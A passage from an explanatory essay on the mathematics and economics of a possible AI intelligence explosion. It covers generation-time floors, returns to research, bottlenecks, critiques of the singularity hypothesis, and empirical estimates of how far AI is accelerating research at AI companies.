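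Anyone who had to live alongside one of these two loops would find the one without a singularity more alarming. If both start at A = 1, that loop reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 in its first three rounds, and its fourth round ends after 2.1 units of time with A at a 620-digit number. The loop with a singularity has gained about 10 after 9.6 units of time and about 100 after 64. At time 100 it has gained only a little over 500, and it blows up at 100.6.

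A curve can steepen because each step rises further than the last or because each step takes less time. Continuous equations blend these two effects. The theorem does establish that when growth happens in discrete rounds, a singularity requires ever shorter rounds, however large the steps become.

Human population growth is a real case of hyperbolic growth driven by a slow feedback loop. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that curve each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so with 20 years to go the population would have had to double in ten years, and then again in five. People cannot shorten the time a child takes to grow up, so the population would have fallen behind the curve even if growth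 had not slowed decades earlier for other reasons.

### A floor under the generation time

Solomonoff's halving series satisfies both of Ord's conditions, since the doublings fit within four years and each adds more than the last. If no doubling can take less than a quarter of a year, the first four still take 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4 years, so A rises 16-fold in 3.75 years. Every later doubling then takes a quarter of a year.

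| Years | A with no floor | A with a floor of 1/4 year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 4.75 | no value | 256 |
| 5.75 | no value | 4,096 |
| 10 | no value | 537 million |

The two columns agree for the first 3.75 years. After that, the loop with a floor grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 every year. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, A would have grown only 32-fold in the whole decade. The yearly factor depends heavily on the floor. It would be 4,096 with a floor of one month and about 4.5 quadrillion with a floor of one week.

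Each round in this example is exactly one doubling, so generation time equals doubling time. In general the two differ, and Ord argues that forecasters should not substitute one for the other. A loop that doubles A every second and a loop that quadruples it every two seconds have the same doubling time but different generation times. Suppose a developer releases one new system a year, and four successive releases multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256, bringing it to 32,768. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5. The doubling times shrink as they do in Solomonoff's series, which heads for a singularity, but here each round still takes a year. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would approach zero, but A would still be finite on every date.

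Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It passes a thousand times its starting value within the first year but never becomes infinite. Someone using only the power law to interpret the first three months would conclude that the growth was hyperbolic.

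### Slow loops and fast loops

How low the floor could be depends on which feedback loop drives the growth. Ord's examples range from decades to seconds. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, takes months. An AI agent could take only seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

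*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, ranks the loops in a similar order. Forethought expects the software loop to have the shortest delays, mainly from training new models, and chip production to have the longest, because it requires new factories. If software improvements alone could not sustain an explosion, software and chip technology improving together still might, though each round of improvement would take longer.

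The whole process cannot necessarily run at the speed of its fastest loop. Ord thinks an agent repeatedly rewriting its scaffold would make some progress and then run out of improvements, because the model inside would not have changed. He gives no experiment for this, but Yudkowsky's optimising compiler stalled in the same way. Further gains would have to wait until a slower loop changed the model. Ord expects each loop to have some minimum time that AI can approach but not go below. He suggests regulators might require leading AI companies to report their generation times for pretraining and for later reinforcement learning.

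### The phases of an explosion

If generation time has a floor and capability has a ceiling, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. In phase 0, people do the research and A grows exponentially at a human pace. In phase 1, AI takes over more and more of the work, and the rounds become shorter. The growth rate rises, so the curve is super-exponential, but the growth rate rises more slowly towards the end of the phase as generation time approaches its floor.

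In phase 2, growth is exponential and faster than in phase 1, with research fully automated and rounds of roughly constant length. In phase 3, A levels off as it approaches its ceiling, so the latter part of the curve is logistic. Ord lists several possible ceilings, most of them well below the limits of intelligence itself.

The exponential growth in phase 2 assumes that each round multiplies A by a constant factor. If each round instead added a constant amount, A would grow linearly once the rounds stopped getting shorter. If the proportional gain per round kept growing, A would keep growing super-exponentially even with a fixed generation time. Ord finds a constant factor plausible, but the floor alone does not imply it.

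Phase 2 might also be too short for anyone to notice. Suppose the ceiling is a million times the starting level, or about 20 doublings. In the worked example with a floor of a quarter of a year, phase 1 covers the first four doublings and the remaining 16 take four years. With a floor of one week, phase 1 would cover the first seven and the remaining 13 would take three months. An observer would see a steep rise followed by a plateau, much as in the damped hyperbola, and could not easily tell that there had been a period of steady exponential growth in between.

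Some evidence suggests that phase 1 has begun, though people disagree about it. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined AI progress at Anthropic using the company's internal data. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration there was due to AI. The same article cites the technologist Ramez Naam's argument that AI progress shows no sign of acceleration yet. METR's guess concerns how fast capability is growing. Even if it is right, placing Anthropic in Ord's sequence would also require knowing whether the company's rounds had become shorter.

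### Many teams, many loops

Ord's theorem describes a single loop in which each round finishes before the next begins. A large AI company has thousands of people and AI agents working in parallel, and they make improvements continually. One could object that with enough people and agents, the time between improvements does go to zero.

Discrete steps alone would not prevent a singularity in that case. Suppose improvements arrive at random at an average rate of A², and each adds 1 to A. The average wait is 1 unit when A is 1, a quarter of a unit when A is 2, a ninth when A is 3, and so on. These average waits add up to about 1.64 units, so infinitely many improvements arrive in a finite time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* sets out a model of this general kind, replacing the smooth equation's continuous progress with discrete improvements at random times while keeping its average speed.

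But the time between improvements is different from the time one improvement takes to help produce another. If a thousand teams each take a month over a project, an improvement comes out about every 44 minutes, but a team that builds on it still needs a month to finish its own. Adding teams shortens the wait between improvements but not the month each project takes, and that month corresponds to Ord's generation time.

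Ord has a second model that covers overlapping work. In a delayed differential equation, the speed of progress today depends on capability at some earlier time:

dA/dt at time t = f(A at time t − T)

If the delay T is one month, research in the first month depends only on capability from before the start, which is finite, so A is finite when the month ends. Research in the second month depends on capability during the first, so A is still finite at the end of the second month, and the same reasoning applies to every later month. A therefore never becomes infinite, although it can grow super-exponentially. A singularity again needs the delay to shrink towards zero. The parallel teams make growth smooth instead of stepwise, but A still stays finite if every route from one improvement to the next has some minimum delay. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* lists the effect of such a deployment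 lag among the questions that the smooth equation cannot answer.

### Does each round need a new model?

The most concrete dispute is about training. A leading AI model takes around three months to train from scratch, and if every round has to include a training run, that seems to set a long minimum generation time. Tom Davidson considered this problem more than a year before Ord's paper, in what he describes as a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

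Davidson's first answer is that training runs can get shorter too. He estimates that, once AI does all the research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as 2 or above 10. Each round of progress also includes retraining, so the pace doubles only if research and training both become twice as fast. Developers normally use gains in training efficiency to train a more capable model, but they can halve the training time by using one doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay would be proportionally much larger if the pace otherwise doubled with every doubling of software, because retraining would raise the number needed from one to two.

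He also built simple spreadsheet models, which gave longer delays. The table shows the months between full automation of AI research and when software goes to infinity in the model. The initial pace of software progress also varies between the rows and is fastest in the last one.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
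|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not modelled |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The delays are longer here because the spreadsheets start with full-length training runs when AI takes over the research, whereas in the six-doublings calculation developers have already been shortening their runs. Davidson concludes that a complete software explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes three months at that point, and much more plausible if it takes a month or less.

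These results do not contradict Ord's theorem. Davidson asks whether retraining stops progress from accelerating. It need not, because training rounds can keep getting shorter for a long time before they reach a minimum length. His models reach infinity because they have no such minimum. In the six-doublings calculation, the training time can halve forever, and in the spreadsheets, half of the computing power trains the model continuously, with no separate rounds. According to Forethought's note, real capabilities would reach some other limit first.

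On Davidson's numbers, software might also reach its efficiency ceiling before training time reaches its floor. If each halving of the training time takes six doublings of software efficiency, getting from three months to one day takes about 39 doublings, which would make software roughly 500 billion times as efficient as at the start. If the ceiling is lower than that, progress would level off while training runs were still getting shorter, and Ord's phase 2 would never happen.

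Davidson's second answer is that some improvements need no retraining. A running system can immediately use better prompts, better tool use and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes less computing power to run. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, might also count. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise concluded that workarounds for the months of training might allow a runaway loop. Ord would reply that such loops are fast because they change so little, and that they run out of improvements sooner. Neither side has measured how much a fixed model can improve in these ways, which would settle the disagreement. Such improvements could greatly lower the floor on the time each cycle takes, but not to zero, because each change still takes some time to devise and test.

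### Whether the infinity matters

Ord concedes that his classification depends on what happens as time or capability goes to infinity, and that no real process gets there. He hopes the same divisions will be useful for finite processes, as often happens with idealised mathematics, but he cannot guarantee it. His theorem includes a pair of loops, one with a singularity and the other with far more growth, which shows that we can infer little about any particular decade from the classification.

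He also accepts that an explosion without a singularity could be dangerous. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress, and society would have a tenth of the time to notice and correct mistakes. If A had been doubling every two years, it would now grow 32-fold each year. That is twice the yearly factor in the example with a quarter-year floor, and it requires no super-exponential growth.

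## The case that growth settles down

A floor on generation time would slow an explosion only after AI had made each round of improvement much shorter. Economists who study research have a reason to expect growth to settle sooner, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and leave harder ones for later. In their standard model, the growth rate of A levels off, so A ends up rising by the same percentage every year, with no ceiling.

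### Jones's equation with AI as the workforce

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. As Ord writes it, the central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

When researchers apply this to AI, A usually measures the efficiency of software. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define A as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level, so A doubles when the computation needed halves. They estimate that A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training needed to match the language model GPT-2.

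L is the amount of research labour, and δ scales its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, g:

g = δL^λ/A^β

At β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth that a given workforce can produce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and data quantity.

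With a fixed workforce, g falls towards zero. Jones explained steady growth by adding population growth to the model. Better technology had let the population grow exponentially, and the growing supply of researchers made up for the rising difficulty of research. If L grows at rate n, g stops changing when L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens at g = λn/β.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Ord takes the amount of labour to be C, the computing power devoted to research, multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

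dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this is the familiar power law with p = 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. Growth economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold by adding up feedback loops. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. In the equation above, a 1% rise in A changes the speed of progress by (1 − β)% directly and by λ% through the larger workforce. If these effects total more than 1%, the speed of progress rises by a larger percentage than A does, so the growth rate of A climbs.

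### Steady growth as an attractor

AI companies keep buying more chips, so let C grow at a rate n. The derivation and numbers that follow are original arithmetic from Ord's equation, and they assume fully automated research. The growth rate is now g = δC^λ A^(λ−β). The first factor, C^λ, grows at the rate λn, and A^(λ−β) grows at the rate (λ − β)g. Adding these gives the proportional rate at which g itself changes:

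(dg/dt)/g = λn − (β − λ)g

If β exceeds λ, this is the logistic equation with the growth rate in place of capability. Its fixed point is

g = λn/(β − λ)

The growth rate g rises when it is below its steady-state value and falls when it is above it. Steady growth is therefore an attractor whose basin includes every positive growth rate, although A itself keeps growing.

In an example with β = 1 and λ = 0.6, compute grows at 40% a year (all rates are compounded continuously). If research labour also grew at 40% a year and improvements in A added nothing to it, growth would settle at λn/β, or 24% a year. With the feedback, it settles at 60%. The feedback therefore multiplies steady growth by 1/(1 − r), which is 2.5 for r = 0.6. This factor is the sum of the fading series from the simple loop, in which each round of extra growth is 0.6 times as large as the last.

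The table shows how g changes for three values of r. All the columns use λ = 0.6 and the same growth in compute, but β varies between them, at 1, 0.6 or 0.5.

| Year | r = 0.6, starting at 24% | r = 0.6, starting at 300% | r = 1, starting at 24% | r = 1.2, starting at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 300% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 31% | 119% | 39% | 41% |
| 5 | 41% | 79% | 80% | 104% |
| 9 | 51% | 66% | 208% | 894% |
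| 20 | 59% | 60% | 2,916% | no value |

When λ equals β, the last term of the rule is zero and g grows exponentially. A then grows doubly exponentially, as it does in Ord's A log A equation, though A would grow only exponentially if compute stopped growing. When λ exceeds β, both terms increase g, which becomes infinite just before year 10.

The two columns for r = 0.6 end at the same growth rate but at very different levels of A. A growth rate of 300% could come from automation that suddenly multiplied the research workforce by 67. The burst fades, but it leaves A permanently about 550 times as high as on the slower path. In the first five years alone, A rises about 560-fold instead of fivefold. Someone living through those years would probably call it an explosion, even though the economist is right that growth settles down.

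If compute stopped growing, the fixed point would drop to zero. In the example, A would then rise roughly as t^2.5, and its growth rate would keep shrinking. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) mean this when they write, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that progress fades over time if r is below 1.

The fixed point also depends on compute growing at a rate that AI does not affect. But AI earns money, and companies spend some of it on chips. Suppose each percentage point of growth in A adds s percentage points to the growth of compute. The term β − λ in the rule then becomes β − λ − λs. With s = 0.5, steady growth in the example is 240% a year instead of 60%, and once s reaches two-thirds there is no steady rate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with loops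 between different fields of research. Their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reached a singularity within six years when AI did all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. An r below 1 for software alone therefore does not guarantee steady growth in the wider economy.

### Harder ideas and scarce inputs

An intelligence explosion needs self-improvement to keep accelerating for a long time. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is a strong claim with weak support. His main reasons are diminishing returns and bottlenecks. Good ideas generally get harder to find, so constant effort brings slower and slower progress. A system may also become excellent at most of the work but still be limited by the part it cannot speed up.

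The historical record supports his first point. Cunningham and colleagues report that in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, technology's direct effect on its own progress is well below the threshold for acceleration, so steady growth has needed ever more research effort. But humans did that research, and better tractors or chips did not proportionally increase the number of researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work than the last, provided that the capacity to do the work grows faster than the work required.

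The r = 1.2 column shows the two effects together. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 41% more research than the one before, after allowing for duplication. But each doubling also doubles the workforce, which does 52% more research a year when λ = 0.6. Even with compute fixed, every doubling would take about 7% less time than the last. Growth could therefore either speed up or settle down as ideas get harder to find, and the dispute is about whether β is larger than λ.

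Research needs computing power to run experiments as well as labour to design them, so a shortage of computing power can be a bottleneck. A million extra researchers are of little use if they are all waiting for the same chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below 1, adding AI labour alone can raise effective research effort only up to a limit.

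For example, suppose effective effort is the harmonic mean of labour and experimental compute (an elasticity of one half), and both start at 1. Ten times as much labour raises effective effort to 1.8, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and no amount of labour gets it to 2. An explosion would then require β to be below zero, so that ideas became easier to find as A rose. If that were true, according to the paper, human researchers could produce an explosion on their own.

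If experimental compute grows at n and nothing can replace it, effective effort eventually grows at n too. Growth then settles at λn/β, which in the example is 24% a year, the same as without any feedback. Complete automation would give AI progress a one-off boost, after which it would grow at the old rate. This would happen even if r were above 1, as long as β was positive.

How much weight this deserves depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute whenever the largest training runs grow, but they do not know whether experiments need this. Small tests may reveal little about what works in the biggest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and further research might let them extrapolate better. If better software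 also reduced the compute each experiment needs, experimental capacity would grow with A, and the feedback would return.

A bottleneck of tasks that AI cannot yet do may also ease. If AI makes 95% of research work instantaneous, the remaining 5% limits the speed-up to 20-fold. If AI then learns to do half of what is left, the limit rises to 40-fold. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth when automation advances fast enough. Their result requires AI to keep learning to do the difficult tasks, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult.

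Cunningham and colleagues allow for an intermediate case, in which growth accelerates for a while and then runs into a shortage of labour, data or compute. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them reviewed the reasons an acceleration might end this way. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these reasons, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Many small innovations

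In *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Hanson argued that the creative insights people most admire matter little for economic growth, and that most of the innovations that matter are tiny changes people make all the time. In a passage that the critical essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he uses this to explain why the time the world economy takes to double has been fairly steady.

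Averaging over many small contributions is enough to produce steady growth. If an economy's growth in a year comes from 10,000 independent innovations of equal size, chance alone would typically move the growth rate by about 1% of its value, compared with about half if it comes from only four.

Hanson thinks foom would need a very large exception to this pattern. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finding one big innovation in the architecture of its AI. Hanson doubts that such an innovation exists. He told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. He also argues, according to the description of the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*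 (2023), that firms are already superintelligences of a kind and improve only slowly.

Hanson still expects growth to jump to a faster mode, most likely because of AI, and thinks another jump might follow within a year or two. He puts the current doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years. On The Jim Rutt Show he estimated that an economy of brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains, could double roughly every month, about 180 times as fast as now. He expects a series of steady growth rates with transitions between them, and he expects the whole economy to take part instead of one small project growing far faster than the rest.

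His argument is stronger against a sudden leap by one team than against acceleration. Growth made up of many small improvements is smooth, but it still accelerates if those improvements make later ones quicker to find. In Jones's equation, for example, progress is smooth and accelerates when λ exceeds β.

The tiny team is also a poor description of AI development in 2026. Chan and colleagues write that the leading companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ now. An ordinary firm cannot copy its best engineer a million times, which weakens the comparison between firms and self-improving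 software. Even so, as Hanson argues, a large organisation may find it hard to turn extra talent into better performance.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, argued that intelligence depends on a brain, a body, an environment and a culture working together. He rejected the idea of a mind that improves itself in isolation. In his view, a person's abilities come largely from language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would bring limited gains because the person's surroundings would become the constraint. He also cited science as a system that already improves itself, and judged that its progress had been roughly linear even though its resources had grown exponentially.

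The first argument is that the environment is another bottleneck. How soon it would limit progress depends on the kind of work. Chan and colleagues note that an AI agent doing AI research can quickly test whether a change speeds up its own progress. In biology, feedback from the real world may be slower, noisier and more expensive. The environment could therefore hold back an AI biologist long before it held back an AI that improves training software.

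That reply preserves the case for a feedback loop but makes the loop less important. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and they allow that only the narrow ones might accelerate. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can verify, and Ord similarly thinks performance on other problems might level off even with unlimited computing power.

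AI systems can also add to the culture that Chollet says intelligence depends on. *From Grind to Grasp* describes writing, printing and digital networks as inventions that let people preserve and share what they had learned, so that others did not have to rediscover it. AI agents that write tools, tests and reports for one another are building a similar culture. Chollet could answer that the outside world still limits how fast such a culture can learn about it.

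Jones designed his equation to reproduce this record in science, where research effort has risen without a matching acceleration in progress. The equation doesn't settle what would happen if each discovery automatically enlarged the workforce. Science has never had that loop at full strength, so its history doesn't show whether the loop would overcome the growing difficulty of research.

### One S-curve or many

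Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a technology forecaster, argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth follows S-curves and that an exponential is only the early part of one. In earlier work, he had fitted a logistic curve to milestones from the history of the universe, life and human society, and concluded that complexity was already growing at about its maximum rate. A logistic curve is steepest halfway up, so if Modis was right, complexity as he measured it could rise only to about twice its level at the time.

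This precise claim applies to one curve and depends on having found its halfway point. Well before that point, as in the earlier logistic example, the data provide little information about the ceiling. The general principle that growth must end is compatible with a ceiling of twice the present level or a trillion times it.

Growth can also continue through a series of S-curves, with a new one taking off as the last one flattens. Kurzweil made this argument about computing, where engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, as each technology neared its limits. Suppose a new technology takes off every five years, and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Each technology follows an S-curve, but their total rises tenfold every five years on average, which is roughly exponential growth.

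The result depends on the timing and size of the curves. If each new technology raised the ceiling by the same amount instead of multiplying it, the total would grow linearly. If the gaps between technologies kept getting shorter, growth would be super-exponential. If no successor arrived, the total would level off at the last ceiling. Modis expects a chain of S-curves to eventually form a larger S-curve, and nothing in the stacking argument guarantees that another technology will always arrive in time.

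Ord argues that the limits of one approach to AI may not be the limits of AI itself. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows for the same resources, and the best possible neural network may use its computing power far less efficiently than some other kind of algorithm. Either limit would level off progress within that approach, but it remains an open question whether a self-improving system could move to a better one. Ord also allows that self-improvement could stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it.

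### What limits on power and bandwidth can prove

Some constraints apply to every technology. Computers need energy, give off heat and have to move data about, so it might seem that a finite power supply must put an end to any explosion. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn this intuition into a theorem. Writing A for capability, they start from the bound

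dA/dt ≤ Φ(A) × φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the improvement that the available power and bandwidth can support at time t, and Φ(A) describes how that improvement varies with the system's capability.

The energy limit in φ comes from Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a data centre with a gigawatt of usable power can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Jafari and colleagues multiply this rate by a constant, the greatest gain in capability a system can get from processing one bit. They make similar calculations for memory and for data moving in and out, and the tightest of the three limits sets φ.

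To prove the theorem, divide the bound by Φ(A) and add up both sides over time:

∫ dA/Φ(A) ≤ ∫ φ(t) dt

With limited power and bandwidth, the right side is finite over any finite period. So if the left side diverges as A goes to infinity, A cannot become infinite in finite time. The integral on the left is the one in Ord's blow-up condition, with Φ in place of f.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about Φ. If Φ(A) is proportional to A or grows more slowly, the integral diverges and the theorem applies. If Φ(A) = A², the integral is finite, the theorem does not apply, and A can reach infinity in finite time even though the power supply never increases. A limit on electricity is not enough to determine which Φ is right.

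The constant gain per bit raises the same difficulty. Physics limits how many bits a data centre can process, but self-improving software is supposed to get more out of each bit. Jafari and colleagues allow for this through Φ, but they assume a fixed upper limit on the other factor. Someone who expects an explosion would dispute that assumption while accepting the physical limit.

Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only A becoming infinite at a finite date, which hardly anyone in this debate expects of a real system. A need not level off, since with Φ(A) = A and constant power it can grow exponentially forever. The preprint also omits several proofs, and one of its formulas for the latest possible blow-up date gives a negative time when a system starts below the threshold for rapid growth. The short proof about resource limits does not depend on that formula.

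The argument for a true plateau also assumes that a given amount of computation can support only so much capability. Ord thinks a limit of this kind is likely and describes several possible ones, some much higher than others. Training data might lack whole areas of knowledge, which could stop progress early. A much higher limit could come from the size of our solar system, which has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion or so stars, since expansion beyond it would be slow. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and would fail to predict some chaotic systems.

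How much the plateau matters depends on the height of the ceiling. At the steady 60% a year in the earlier example, A would reach a ceiling a thousand times its present level in less than 12 years if nothing slowed it on the way. Reaching a ceiling a trillion times its present level would take 46 years at the same rate.

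## How strong the feedback is

In the economists' model, software progress accelerates if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but when growth is steady, software efficiency grows r times as fast as research inputs, so dividing the first growth rate by the second gives r.

### Estimating r from past progress

Cunningham and colleagues made this calculation with published figures. They assumed that software efficiency had tripled every year, following a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. They also assumed that research inputs had tripled every year, because staff at the leading companies had grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. Equal growth gives r = 1, which is the threshold.

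That result depends heavily on rounding. The growth rates in the calculation are logarithms, so if software efficiency triples each year while inputs double, r is ln 3/ln 2, or 1.58. The table shows the same calculation for each estimate of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if inputs double each year | r if inputs triple each year |
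|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 3.32 | 2.10 |

The values run from 0.37 to 3.32, so the published data do not show whether software is above or below the threshold. The bottom two rows are more relevant to the argument, because a self-improving system would work on every stage, but they differ by a factor of nearly two.

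The inputs are no easier to measure. Research effort combines people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI assistants, and each should be weighted by its share of spending. If salaries were a third of the budget and doubled each year, and chips were the rest and grew 3.3-fold, effort would grow about 2.8-fold. The one-third figure comes from a 2024 estimate of what companies spent to train models, which isn't the same as a research budget. Headcounts also include people who do no research, and outsiders know little about how much computing power went into training models released since 2024.

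Leaving AI assistance out of research inputs also makes r look too high, because inputs then appear to grow more slowly than they did. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. The shortcut also assumes steady growth, which a strengthening feedback loop would disturb.

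In earlier studies, Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated from historical data that, with a fixed human workforce, past software progress does not speed up further progress enough to cause acceleration by itself. This implies only that β is positive, so r could still be 0.5 or 3.

### The strength of the whole loop

The test r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers. Neither is true yet, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two quantities: the percentage rise in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%, and the percentage rise in capability when software efficiency rises by 1%.

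The product is the strength of the loop. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even when a company adds no people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

The scale used here for capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Judging from past models, gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more software efficiency or 15% more training compute. To produce as much efficiency as it took to gain, a point must therefore lead to a further 15% gain in efficiency. With r = 1, it must make research 15% more productive to do this.

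Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that each point has actually raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.59, which is below the threshold, but they think the return per point has been rising and could cross it soon.

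The estimate of 0.59 depends on r, so it is at least as uncertain as r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and inputs threefold, r is 2.1, and the same 9% gives a strength of 1.2, which would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. With the 2.5-fold estimate for the largest models, the strength falls to 0.49. A reader who accepts the 9% can therefore conclude either that the loop already sustains itself or that it doesn't, depending on which row of the table they use.

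A second way to estimate the return per point gives a lower figure. If a company spends its budget well, a 1% increase in an input that takes 20% of the budget should raise research effort by 0.2%. The computing power that runs AI researchers is one such input, and better models make each unit of it more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite older data suggesting that one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more of this computing power. Multiplying that percentage by the computing power's share of the budget gives the return per point.

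To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers under the more generous figure of 30%, or slightly more than the whole budget under the less generous one. Even a 9% return implies a share of 30% to 60%, but Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is probably still low. Either one of these numbers must be wrong, or companies are spending far less on AI researchers than would be worthwhile. No company has published its share.

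Reports from inside the companies support the higher return, but they measure different things. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure for its own staff at roughly four times. Anthropic also counted eight times as much merged code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this increase implies coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the code was as good and concise as before.

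Suppose that coding is a third of research and that the other two-thirds can partly substitute for it, so that output rises with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code would then produce twice as much research. This result depends largely on the condition about quality, because an AI agent can write a long program where a person would have written a short one. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

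### When experiments need hardware

Doubling each researcher's output would not double progress if researchers had to wait for chips to test their new ideas. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute. With compute fixed, extra labour can raise progress only up to a limit if this elasticity is below 1, but there is no such limit if it is 1 or more.

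In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a formula he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Its elasticity of substitution is 1. The table compares this formula with the earlier harmonic mean, which has an elasticity of one half. Compute stays fixed in both.

| Research labour | Progress at elasticity 1 | Progress at elasticity 1/2 |
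|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 1.98 |

The two assumptions give similar results when AI only doubles the labour supply, but they diverge when it multiplies labour by ten or more. That larger range is the one that matters for an explosion, and there is no data on it. The speedup in research from AI so far is therefore weak evidence that compute will not limit research later.

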